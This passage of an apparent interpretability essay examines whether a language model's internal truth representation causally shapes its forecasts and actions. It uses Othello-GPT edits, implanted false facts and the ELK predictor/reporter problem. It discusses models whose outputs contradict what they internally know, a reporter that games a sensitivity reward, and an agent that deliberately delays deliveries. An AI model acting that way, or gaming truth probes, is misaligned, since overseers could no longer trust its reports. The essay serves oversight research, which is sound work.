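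Some of their example questions are also poor tests of whether the model treats a claim as true. One example paired the claim that a telescope had found an Earth-like planet orbiting Proxima Centauri with the question of how long a probe at a fifth of the speed of light would take to get there. The answer, about 21 years, follows from the distance to the star and would be the same if the planet didn't exist. Another question was how many years separated two events "based on this account", which invites the model to suppose the account is true. In a two-step test, the experimenter should check beforehand that the answer differs when the claim is false and that the wording doesn't invite the model to suppose the claim is true.

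These studies show that changing what a model has learned can change its conclusions several reasoning steps away. They can't identify which direction carries the change, because fine-tuning may alter many features at once. Fine-tuning probably also changes the model's estimate of human opinion, since the synthetic documents include textbooks and news articles that treat the false fact as common knowledge. If a truth probe's output for the false fact changes to "true", the probe could be tracking either the model's estimate of what is true or its estimate of what people believe.

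An experimenter could separate the model's own estimate of truth from its estimate of human opinion by training it on documents in which cakes bake best at 450°F but almost every baker believes 350°F is best. The two estimates should then give opposite readings of "Cakes bake best at 450°F". If the model's maintenance budgets for bakeries assume hot ovens, she can flip each candidate direction at that claim in turn, without letting the model write whether the claim is true, and see which flip brings the budgets back down.

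## Testing dependence in predictions of observations

A model that uses a claim in its reasoning should also use it to make predictions. If it treats it as true that a freezer lost power overnight, it should predict a higher reading on the thermometer inside the next morning. To test this, the experimenter flips the model's representation of a claim about a situation along the candidate direction, then asks the model to predict something the situation would produce, such as a sensor reading, a program's output or a legal move in a game. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer, so the experimenter can detect shifts too small to change its top prediction.

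### A forecast that never mentions the fact

Suppose a prompt describes two flasks, one labelled "ethanol" and the other "acetone". Both labels are correct on Monday evening, and security footage shows that nobody enters the room that night. On Tuesday morning, someone pins up a note that reads "Somebody swapped the two labels overnight." The staff haven't seen the footage, so they believe the note. A technician then heats the flask labelled "ethanol" at sea level until the liquid boils, and the model has to predict the thermometer reading.

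Ethanol boils at 78°C and acetone at 56°C, so a model that relies on the footage predicts 78°C. The experimenter sets the candidate direction to "true" at the full stop that ends the note. If the prediction depends on that direction, it should change to 56°C. An intervention that only made the model more inclined to say "true", or to repeat words from the note, wouldn't produce 56°C. Nor would one that made the model ignore the note, because it would still predict 78°C. The note is also a disagreement item, since the model's own estimate (*W*) is "false" and its estimate of what the staff would say (*H*) is "true".

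She can compare the probabilities before and after the flip. The other two readings here are the boiling points of methanol and water.

| Predicted reading | 56°C | 65°C | 78°C | 100°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flip | 5% | 5% | 80% | 10% |
| After the flip | 55% | 6% | 25% | 14% |

The change in the log-odds of 56°C against 78°C measures how far the forecast has moved in the expected direction:

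$$\Delta = \ln\frac{0.55}{0.25} - \ln\frac{0.05}{0.80} = 0.79 + 2.77 = 3.56$$

The combined probability of the two irrelevant readings rises only from 15% to 20%, so the flip has done more than confuse the model. A third flask, labelled "water", can serve as a control, since the flip shouldn't change the forecast for it.

### Othello-GPT

The clearest precedent comes from the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board.

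In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the model never saw a board or the rules. On new games, its top predicted move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because a version trained without a quarter of the possible games did almost as well (0.02%).

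Li and colleagues then trained a probe for each square to classify it as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, but a probe with one hidden layer was wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer. To test whether the model used this information, they picked one square and adjusted the activations at the latest move, in small steps, until the probe predicted a different state for that square. They made this edit in the fourth layer and every later one.

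They scored the forecast by its number of errors. If the edited board had three legal moves, for example, they took the model's three most likely moves and counted one error for each illegal move among them and one for each legal move left out. Suppose the legal moves are C4, D3 and E6 before the edit and D3, E6 and F5 after it. A model that ignored the edit would make two errors, by predicting C4 and missing F5. The table shows the average number of errors, scored against the edited board, for the model's original predictions and for its predictions after the edit. It also includes a later experiment from *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023).

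| Edit to one square | Errors without the edit | Errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, boards that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, boards that legal play can't reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, changing a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, removing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The edited model predicts almost exactly the moves that would be legal on a board represented only in its activations. This is a directed change, and the results on unreachable boards are especially convincing because those boards can't have appeared in training.

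Editing a single layer had a weaker effect. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the next layer restored the disc's original colour, and this stopped only when they repeated the edit in later layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the activations to scratch paper, where several layers build the board while other computations are already using it. Controlling a world model may require edits at several layers, though reading one layer may be enough to monitor it.

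Nanda and colleagues found that the linear probes had failed because they classified squares as black, white or empty, whereas Othello-GPT represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. A black disc is therefore "mine" on odd turns and "yours" on even ones, and no weighted sum can convert one description into the other. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached up to 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for black, white and empty. Adding the relevant direction at every layer then changed the model's predictions as effectively as the earlier, more complicated method had.

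The same problem could arise with truth. If a model represented whether a sentence agrees with the current speaker, a probe for "true" and "false" and a flip along the probe's direction might both fail, even though the model had the information in another form.

In the second half of a game, Othello-GPT often computed the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, so it probably has some shortcut for crowded boards. But editing the board in 1,000 such positions still left only 0.112 errors on average. A flip can therefore control a forecast even when the model could have made it another way. Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for discs that had just changed colour. Subtracting it for one such disc left 0.486 errors, against 1.686 without the edit. Two different features of the same square can both change the forecast, so the experimenter has to compare the sizes of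 their effects.

### Why a square is easier to test than a sentence

A short program can list the legal moves for any Othello board, so the experimenter knows what a successful edit should produce. The consequences of a false claim about a flask are harder to work out, because they depend on everything else the model knows about flasks. Each square also has its own directions, whereas all the claims in a prompt may share one truth direction, so the experimenter can separate them only by choosing where to intervene. Finally, a model can't predict legal moves reliably without some information about the board, but it can often predict the next word of a text without determining whether the last sentence was true.

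The most important difference is that *H* has no counterpart in the random games. A computer chose each move at random from the legal ones, so an estimate of what some player believes about the board would not help predict the next move.

Li and colleagues also trained a version on championship games, which is closer to a language model's situation because people produced the data. To see what each model's predictions depended on, they changed its representation of one square at a time and recorded how far the probability of the predicted move fell. For the model trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. For the championship model, many others mattered too, which makes sense because expert players choose moves for strategic reasons. Predicting data that people produce therefore takes more than information about the state of the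 world.

### Successors in language models

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) brought these experiments closer to ordinary language models by training seven existing ones, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy without supervision. This shows that larger models also represent the board, but it is weaker evidence that they use it than editing the representation and observing the effect on their predictions.

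A language model can also build a representation of a new situation from its prompt and then fail to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned ordinary words to the squares of a grid and showed models long random walks over it, in which each word was followed by the word for a neighbouring square. The models' activations came to reflect the layout of the grid. But when the models saw examples of a rule such as "two steps down" and had to apply it to a new word, their accuracy was about 40% at best on a 4 × 4 grid. With the coordinates written out in the prompt, some models passed 75%, so the rule wasn't the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues call a representation *inert* for a given context if an experimenter can decode it but it plays no causal role in the response.

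Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, got models to make more use of such representations by putting solved examples before the question, each with a different assignment of words to squares. The examples improved the predictions of nine models, even though a probe could recover the layout equally well without them. They then erased the part of the activations that carried the layout, refitting the probe and erasing again 20 times, and compared the damage with that from erasing random directions of matched size. The extra damage from erasing the layout was greater when the prompt contained solved examples.

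A model can therefore use a direction under one prompt but not under another, so a test should use the kind of prompt in which the model will work. The examples also moved the representation, so probes fitted with them could not read the layout without them. An experimenter who follows the advice to freeze a direction therefore has to check that it still reads the claim in the forecasting prompt. Matsutani and colleagues caution that the use they found is only partial, and that other factors, such as ruling out answers, also improved the forecasts. Erasing a representation can show that forecasts get worse without it, but it doesn't let the experimenter predict which wrong answer the model should give, as editing an Othello board does.

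Where the flip is made also matters. Othello-GPT represents the whole board at its latest move, but Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* that language models don't keep a running account of a situation in this way. Their prompts describe seven boxes, then add, remove and move objects, and finally ask what one box contains. In the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama, probes at the last token for whether an object was in that box were right almost 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Probes for which box each mentioned object was in were right less than 30% of the time. The model seems to gather the relevant sentences only when it reaches the question.

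In the flask example, the model may likewise work out what the flask contains only when it has to predict the temperature. If it hasn't evaluated the note by the full stop, flipping the candidate direction there may not change the prediction. The experimenter should then also read and flip the candidate at the last token before the answer, taking extra care that the flip doesn't directly raise or lower the predicted temperature.

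Tang and colleagues found that when CodeLlama reads "Remove the jar from Box 2", it attaches a kind of tag to the jar that makes the word "jar" less likely as an answer for any box. It doesn't update its representation of Box 2. An experimenter who accidentally triggered a similar mechanism could think she had changed the model's representation of the situation when she had only suppressed a word. Testing forecasts that share no words with the claim avoids this mistake.

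### Predicting text and predicting outcomes

The main difficulty with a forecasting test is that a base model learns to predict text that people write, including their mistakes. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call a false answer an *imitative falsehood* if it has high probability under the model's training distribution. They wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. When asked this, the smallest version of GPT-3 made a remark about glass reflecting light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

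The best model gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, partly because Lin and colleagues had dropped many questions that GPT-3 answered correctly. Models trained with newer methods, such as InstructGPT, did better but remained well behind the human. All these models are now obsolete, so the 58% doesn't show how well current assistants would do. A high score today would be hard to interpret, because the questions and answers have been public since 2021 and a model may have learned them.

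The incentive remains, however. Suppose 70% of the writers who begin "If you smash a mirror, you will have" continue with seven years of bad luck. If a model gives that continuation the probability $q$, its average loss on this choice is

$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest at $q = 0.7$, where it is 0.61. If an experimenter flips *H* and $q$ falls to 0.05, the loss rises to 2.11 because the flip makes the model wrong about what people believe. The loss does not depend on whether mirrors bring bad luck. A current assistant may well deny the superstition when a user asks about it, but it still has to predict that a character who believes it will express it.

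The same situation can therefore favour either candidate, depending on the question. Suppose the laboratory's newsletter goes out before anyone has seen the footage. It warns staff about the swapped labels and gives the boiling point of the liquid in the flask labelled "ethanol". If the model predicts both outcomes correctly, the two flips should have opposite effects:

| | No change | *W* flipped | *H* flipped |
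|---|---|---|---|
| What will the thermometer read? | 78°C | 56°C | 78°C |
| What boiling point will the newsletter give? | 56°C | 56°C | 78°C |

The experimenter should therefore score predictions of the thermometer reading, not of the newsletter's number, because outcomes mustn't depend on anyone's opinion of the claim. To check an item, she can imagine that everybody changes their mind about the claim. The newsletter's number would then change, but the ethanol would boil at the same temperature. Share prices, votes and review scores fail this check because they depend on what people believe.

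The thermometer question leaves one gap. The story's author told the model about the footage, and the model may just be predicting the number this author would write. A feature for "what the narrator takes to be true" would agree with *W* on every item where the experimenter invents the facts. To tell this feature apart from *W*, she needs to test predictions of outcomes that no author decided.

Suppose a line of Python sells `round(2.5)` tickets at £10 each, and a programmer's comment next to it reads "This line sells three tickets." Python rounds 2.5 to the nearest even number, so the program prints 20, although most people who learned rounding at school would expect 30. *W* is "false" for the comment if the model knows this rule, and *H* is "true". If setting *W* to "true" at the comment changes the model's forecast of the output from 20 to 30, the model isn't following a narrator, because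 the only person who mentions the number of tickets is wrong.

Some developers now train models directly on outcomes of this kind. *Debugging code world models* (2026) describes models trained on records of real program runs to predict, after each statement, the next step and the resulting values of the variables. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict the actual next observation after an agent's action in seven kinds of environment, including terminals, websites and web search. Such training favors reliance on *W* more than training on prose alone does, but the environments differ. A terminal's output depends on the state of the computer, whereas a web search returns pages that people wrote, and predicting those may require *H*.

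Prompts from this line of work can serve as test items with small changes. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) gives a model the task, the history, the current observation and the latest action in ScienceWorld, a text environment, and asks for the next observation. The experimenter should first remove the instruction to reason step by step, since it could lead the model to judge whether a sentence is true before making its prediction. She could then flip the candidate direction at one sentence of the history and score the prediction against what the environment returns.

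### The predictor and the reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a theoretical version of the problem. An AI guards a diamond in a vault. Its *predictor* receives camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People choose the actions whose predicted footage looks good. But a robber might put a screen in front of the camera, so that the footage looks fine even though the diamond is gone. The predictor may have to represent the screen to predict the footage accurately, so Christiano and colleagues want to add a *reporter*, a second output that answers questions using the information the predictor represents.

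The reporter is trained on cases simple enough for people to label correctly, and two very different reporters do equally well on them. The *direct translator* looks up the relevant facts in the predictor's model of the situation and puts them into human terms. The *human simulator* takes the predicted footage and works out what a person watching it would believe. When the robber's trick is good enough to fool people, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator says it is safe. If the labels contain human mistakes, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces those mistakes.

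In the basic case, a test of predictive dependence separates the human simulator from the direct translator. The human simulator forms its estimate by reading the predicted footage, so flipping that estimate can't change the footage. The direct translator reads features that the predictor used to produce the footage, so if an experimenter flips the predictor's estimate of whether there is a screen, the predicted footage should change. This matches one of Christiano and colleagues' informal criteria for saying that a model knows something, which is that a feature of its computation correlates robustly with the fact and that this correlation causes the model to achieve a lower loss.

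This case is simpler because the predictor forecasts what a camera will record, whereas a language model predicts human writing and estimates what people believe as an intermediate step.

Christiano and colleagues describe a case in which even the readings of instruments such as cameras can depend on what people believe. A robber tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. The predictor may then estimate what people will believe first and use that estimate to predict whether the theft happens. Flipping the estimate of human belief would therefore change the predicted reading of a scale under the diamond. The rule about opinion has to cover the whole chain of causes, excluding any outcome that depends on somebody who acts on what she or others believe.

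This test also can't identify a feature that represents a fact with no observable consequences. With a perfect screen in place, the camera shows the same picture whether or not the diamond is there, so flipping the predictor's estimate of where the diamond is doesn't change the predicted footage. The experimenter needs another observation that the fact affects, such as the reading on the scale or footage from after the screen tears. If the robber has permanently defeated every sensor, there is no such observation and the test fails. It therefore doesn't meet the standard set by Christiano and colleagues, who were looking for a method that works even in the worst case.

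In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes in the middle layers usually still gave the right answer. This shows that a model can retain correct information that its output contradicts, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, an experimenter could ask for a forecast that depends on the answer, in prompts with and without "Bob", and flip the model's activations along the probe's direction each time.

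Using the test as a training signal would be risky. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers a related proposal to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state. A bad reporter can get this reward by using that state as a random seed to choose among the stories a person would find consistent with the footage. Its answers then vary with the predictor's state without reflecting the predictor's latent knowledge. The forecasting test would catch this trick, because flipping such an answer would leave the forecast unchanged. But training against the test could well produce a feature that affects forecasts just enough to pass, so it is safer to use the test to check directions that researchers found by other means.

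## Testing dependence in task actions

Actions matter most to anyone monitoring an AI agent, but they are harder to interpret than reasoning or predictions because they depend on what the model is trying to achieve as well as on its estimate of the facts. The test needs a task where the best action depends on whether one claim is true and a program can work out that action. The experimenter flips the candidate direction at the claim and checks whether the model switches to the action that would be best if the claim had the opposite truth value.

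Suppose a model dispatches lorries to a port. The city's website carries the notice "The bridge is closed today", and the drivers believe it, but toll records in the prompt show that hundreds of lorries have crossed the bridge this morning. The model has three routes to choose from:

| Route | Time if the bridge is open | Time if the bridge is closed |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 20 minutes | 80 minutes, because the lorry has to turn back |
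| Ring road | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Old road | 55 minutes | 55 minutes |

The model is told to get the lorry to the port as early as possible. If it relies on the toll records, it will use the bridge. Its own estimate *W* is then "false" for the notice, and its estimate of human opinion *H* is "true". Setting *W* to "true" at the end of the notice should make the model send the lorry round the ring road. The old road is never the best choice, so choosing it indicates an error unrelated to the bridge.

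A partial flip can change a model's forecast without changing its action. If the model gives the bridge a probability $p$ of being open, the bridge route takes $80 - 60p$ minutes on average, which is faster than the 45-minute ring road when $p$ is above 35/60, or 58%. A flip that lowers $p$ from 95% to 60% therefore leaves the route the same, but a further drop to 55% changes it. The experimenter can detect these smaller shifts by varying how long the ring road takes. If the model uses the ring road only when it takes less than 23 minutes before the flip, it is acting as if $p$ were 95%. If it uses the ring road whenever it takes less than 62 minutes after the flip, it is acting as if $p$ were 30%. This is Ramsey's idea of measuring a belief by what someone would do because of it. The percentages assume that the model minimises average time, but a change in the switching point is informative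 even if the model is more cautious.

### The same estimate under different goals

Suppose a second model has the goal of making the lorry late. Its best choice is to send the lorry by the old road if it takes the bridge to be open, and to the bridge if it takes the bridge to be closed.

| The model's estimate | Route if it wants the lorry early | Route if it wants the lorry late |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is open | Bridge | Old road |
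| The bridge is closed | Ring road | Bridge |

The bridge is open. Flipping the estimate from "open" to "closed" delays the first model's lorry by 25 minutes. The same flip makes the second model's lorry arrive 35 minutes sooner, because the model sends it over a bridge that it wrongly takes to be closed. An experimenter who scored the models by arrival time would find that the flip harmed one and helped the other, although it changed both models' estimates in the same way.

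A researcher can give one model each goal in turn, for example in a simulation where it works first for the haulage firm and then for a rival. If the direction only makes the model favour the ring road or avoid the bridge, it will push the model's choices the same way under both goals. If it carries the model's estimate of whether the bridge is open, it should push the model away from the bridge under one goal and towards it under the other.

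If she doesn't know the model's goal, she can edit the toll records to show no crossings since midnight and see which route the model picks. She then tests whether the flip makes the model pick that same route, even if she thinks another route is better. This works for any goal that stays the same in both runs.

A model might also want to please the drivers, who expect to use the ring road. It would then send them there even though *W* indicates that the bridge is open, and flipping *H* would change the route. *H* would affect the action because the goal concerns the drivers' opinions, but it would still not be the model's own estimate of whether the bridge is open. Stating the intended goal in the prompt makes this less likely, though the model may not adopt it.

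### Measuring how well an action fits a belief

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* tests gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on a 9 × 9 grid written as text, where the model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step, the model was shown the whole grid and whether it held the key, wrote its reasoning, and moved left, right, up or down. The grid has only 142 possible states, so a program can calculate the best moves exactly.

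The researchers trained probes to read the agent's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. They combined the three readings into a probability for each state and treated these probabilities as the agent's belief. They then inferred what the agent valued from its moves, by fitting a value for each state so that moves leading to higher-valued states would be more probable.

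Let $Q(s, a)$ be the value of the state that action $a$ leads to from state $s$, and let $\mathbb{E}$ be the average over states, weighted by the decoded belief. If the agent takes action $a$, the *belief-action gap* is

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[Q(s, a')] - \mathbb{E}[Q(s, a)]$$

and the value of knowing the state is

$$I = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s, a')\right] - \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[Q(s, a')]$$

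Their sum is the expected regret, the average amount by which the action falls short of the best action in each state.

Suppose the dispatching model gives the bridge an 80% chance of being open but picks the ring road. The bridge would take 32 minutes on average and the ring road takes 45, so the belief-action gap is 13 minutes. Someone who learned whether the bridge was open before choosing would average 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 45 = 25 minutes, which is 7 minutes less than always taking the bridge. The model's expected regret is therefore 45 − 25 = 20 minutes, of which 13 come from failing to act on its belief and 7 from not knowing whether the bridge is open.

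The researchers calculated these quantities for 3,194 decisions, once for a move they forced the model to make straight from the prompt and once for the move it made after reasoning. The quantities are in the same units as the fitted values.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |

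After reasoning, the agent's moves fitted the decoded belief better, even though the probes decoded the state less precisely. On states held out from probe training, the probes identified the agent's exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it. The better fit therefore doesn't seem to come from a more precise estimate of the state. But the probes read only the last three tokens of the reasoning, so the information about position may have stayed at earlier tokens.

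The fitted values predicted only 29.2% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, while guessing among four moves would get 25%. Values that fit the agent's moves better tend to produce a smaller gap, so part of the fall from 0.467 to 0.268 may reflect a better fit. A small gap is also only correlational evidence. The test needs a flip because the agent could be using other information that happens to agree with the probes.

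In three cases from the same study, the agent walked into a wall. When the researchers asked the model about the same grid, it correctly said that the way was blocked. But they asked in a separate run, so the model may not have worked this out when it chose the move.

### Reasoning text that names the action

An agent usually writes reasoning before it acts, and that text strongly influences what it does. The grid researchers took the prompt from one decision and added the opening of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. The model then gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that had originally followed the added reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that had originally followed the prompt.

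The researchers often changed the model's move by inserting a single sentence, which began "Wait, I should double-check this" and asserted that the model's second choice was correct. When the model had been less than 70% sure of its original move, it switched to the inserted move every time. When it had been at least 95% sure, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence that named no move changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

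In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) altered the written reasoning of a driving model from the carmaker Li Auto. The model receives a camera image from a car park and an instruction such as "exit parking", writes its reasoning and then gives a direction. They scored the directions by F1, which combines precision and recall, on a scale up to 100. The score fell from 72.14 to 11.84 when they replaced the reasoning with a fixed text that ended in a right turn, and to 16.80 when they kept the model's own reasoning and reversed only the words for directions.

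Lin and colleagues conclude that the model follows the conclusion of the reasoning and isn't just matching words. The second experiment doesn't establish this, because the reversed text still contains a decision that the model could copy. In one of their examples, the text mentions a sign pointing left to the lifts but ends with a decision to turn right. A model that drew its own conclusion from the sign would turn left. In a second task, the model had to output a path as coordinates, which the inserted text didn't contain, and the average error grew only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. That fits the copying explanation, although Lin and colleagues point out that drawing a path also relies more on the image.

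Both studies inserted text that named the action itself, so they show that an agent tends to take the action stated in its reasoning, but not that the action depends on a premise. To test dependence on a premise in the lorry example, the experimenter would have to insert "The bridge really is closed" without naming any route.

She can keep the written reasoning from affecting the action by making the model act first and explain afterwards. Lin and colleagues trained a version of the driving model to do this, and it scored 74.50, compared with 72.14 for the version that reasoned first and 73.49 for a version trained without reasoning. They also blanked out each input and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct decision. In the version that reasoned first, the log-probability fell by 1.81 without the reasoning, about a sixfold drop in probability, and by only 0.25 without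 the image. In the version that acted first, it fell by 1.27 without the image. Part of this difference may come from training, since each version learned its own order.

A test that makes the model act without reasoning first may also understate how much the model uses its estimate in normal work. In the grid task, the model's moves matched its decoded belief less closely when it had no chance to reason.

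### Weak control from activation edits

The grid researchers also tried to change the agent's move by editing its activations at up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning. A probe on these tokens could predict how settled the model was on a move, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on held-out data. But adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, as often as adding a random direction of the same length. Replacing a few dimensions with those from a decision with a different move never had the intended effect. Replacing all the activations at those tokens produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases at the best layer they tried.

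It would be easy to take this as evidence that the agent's actions don't depend on its internal estimates, but several other explanations remain open:

1. *The edit targeted the wrong property.* How settled a model is on a move is different from which move it prefers, and both are different from where it thinks it is or whether it takes the door to be open. Nobody flipped an estimate of the state.
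2. *The information was elsewhere.* Even replacing everything at those tokens changed most moves very little, so the model was probably also reading the grid and the earlier reasoning directly.
3. *The edit came too late.* By forcing an answer at many points in the reasoning, the researchers found where the preferred move stopped changing. In the median decision this happened 49% of the way through, so the last 12 tokens came long after it.
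4. *The method may not work on this model.* The researchers know of no direction that does steer this model's moves, so they can't tell a poor edit from a representation that the model doesn't use.

They conclude only that these particular edits don't reliably control the action. The full-replacement result is the most useful, because it suggests that even a perfect flip of a single direction at this site would have changed only perhaps a fifth of the moves.

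Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, came closer to the proposed test. They had three open models play games with hidden information. In the simplest game, the model and an opponent each choose A or B in every round, and the model has to infer the opponent's fixed strategy from past rounds. Probes on the model's activations usually estimated this strategy more accurately than the model could state it. Steering the activations towards particular beliefs had only a weak effect on the models' final actions.

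Such games often can't reveal dependence. In one of their example prompts, B earns more points than A whatever the opponent does (9.6 against 4.2, or 7.9 against 4.4), so no belief about the opponent should change the choice. They sampled the payoffs at random, and when all four payoffs are independent, one action is always better in half of the games. A test of dependence should use only the other half.

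Sobotka and colleagues also calculated that acting optimally on the decoded beliefs would have improved payoffs in about 95% of games. The models may have good estimates and fail to act on them, or they may never have computed anything as accurate as the probe's estimates to choose their actions. The second explanation is possible because the researchers trained the probes on the true strategies and defined a belief as the most accurate information that a linear probe can extract. The models also tended to favour one action letter over the other, which explains part of the shortfall and is a good reason to randomise the labels.

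*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related experiment in which amplifying the representation of a belief the model hadn't selected shifted the model's final decision in the intended direction more often than chance. The measure counts even a small shift in that direction as a success, so it doesn't show how often the model would have acted differently.

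### Guess the Capital

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) changed models through training rather than by editing their activations, and tested whether a false fact affected a decision as well as the direct answer. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each chosen country, and trained matched control models on true statements.

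The next test used a game called Guess the Capital. A board shows eight cities, including the true and the false capital. A fixed program asks the model seven questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, with a different group of four each time. Each city has a pattern of answers that would be correct if it were the capital, and any two patterns differ on exactly four questions. The program picks the city whose pattern best matches the model's answers, so one wrong answer doesn't change the choice. The model doesn't see the board and doesn't know that its answers lead to a choice.

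When Tian and Rizoiu tested the fact directly, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100% of cases. In the game, the program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did for the controls. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct preferred the false capital in 99.4% of the direct comparisons, but the false capital's share of choices in the game rose only from 1.1% to 2.8%. For Gemma-2-9B, that share rose from 3.1% to 13.4%.

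The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, shows where most of the difference arises. On a single question that put the true and the false capital on opposite sides, it favoured the false side on 42.4% of boards. To win, the false capital usually needs at least three of the four answers that separate it from the true one. If each answer independently went the false way with probability 0.424, this would happen with probability

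$$4 \times 0.424^3 \times 0.576 + 0.424^4 \approx 0.21$$

The program actually picked the false capital on 21.3% of boards. The calculation ignores ties and the other cities, but it suggests that the program's rule adds little that needs explaining. The large drop, from 100% to 42%, comes from replacing the prompt "The capital of France is" with a question about whether the capital is one of four cities.

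The study therefore mainly compares ways of asking the model questions. The model never acts, because Tian and Rizoiu had an outside program make every choice so that only the model's answers could vary. Training on false statements also changes a model in more ways than flipping one direction does. Like the implanted-fact studies, the experiment can show that a model's direct answers about a fact poorly predict how it uses the fact elsewhere, but it can't identify a direction that the model's own actions depend on.

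It does show two ways in which a direct question can mislead. First, a fact can seem unharmed after training has weakened it. After training with only 500 false statements per fact, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the choice moved from the true capital to the false one. The average advantage of the true capital in these cases had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 in log-probability per token, a fall from near certainty to almost no preference that the verdicts alone would not have shown.

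Tian and Rizoiu also tested repair. They trained models on data in which false statements replaced the true ones, then retrained them on the true facts. The retrained models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but the program chose correctly on only 10.8% of boards, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. The low score reflected damage rather than a lingering false belief, because the program picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards and the answers to its questions were close to random. Retraining restored most of the performance when the true statements had stayed in the training data alongside the false ones.

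A smaller experiment in the same study compares two prompts for one two-step question, which currency people use in the capital of Chile. The model had learned that the capital is Berlin. When asked for only the currency, it answered with the Chilean peso. When asked to name the capital first, it wrote Berlin and then the euro. Only four prompts, all from one model, met the conditions for a clean comparison. The peso answer also isn't evidence that the model ignored the false capital, since it can recall Chile's currency without using the capital. A test of action needs questions that can't be answered by skipping the first step.

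Tian and Rizoiu also studied real misinformation, Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires that claimed New South Wales police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people over fire offences of all kinds and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. Models trained on the posts asserted arrests for arson in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training, but only 7 of the 15 gave the number 183. When the researchers varied the wording and the number separately, models trained on the phrase "arrests for arson" made the assertion even when the text gave the correct number, 24. Models trained on the number 183 never made it when the text referred to charges.

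They also applied fixed thresholds of 50 and 100 to the models' reported number of people charged. As training continued, the models reported 183 less often (22 of 48 replies, then 3), but wrong threshold decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96, often because the models now said 133. Neutral training also produced 68 wrong decisions, so the posts explain only part of the total. A sentence can contain several claims, and a decision may depend on just one of them. If the notice about the bridge also said that the closure would last a week, the experimenter would need to know which claim her flip had changed.

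### Designing a test of action

First, the model must make the choice itself, in a task it can do. Tian and Rizoiu also asked some models to choose between A and B directly, but one version of Llama, trained only on true statements, repeated a passage of its training text on all 768 prompts, so a test on it would have measured nothing. The experimenter should therefore keep only items on which the model picks the bridge when the toll records show crossings and the ring road when they don't. This also removes items with a shortcut and games in which one action is always best.

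She should then find out when the model settles on a route by forcing it to choose at several points as it reads the prompt and reasons. If its preference is already firm before the flip, she can't learn much from the flip. As in the other tests, she should also confirm that replacing all the activations at the chosen tokens with those from the run with edited toll records changes the route the model chooses.

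As in the reasoning test, the model should answer either immediately or after a fixed passage of reasoning. In this test, the passage must not mention the state of the bridge or any route. She should run every item under both goals.

For the score, success won't do, because it rises for a model that wants the lorry late. She can measure how far the choice moves towards the target, the route that the model takes when the records themselves change:

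$$\text{movement} = \frac{P_{\text{flip}} - P_{\text{control}}}{P_{\text{edited}} - P_{\text{control}}}$$

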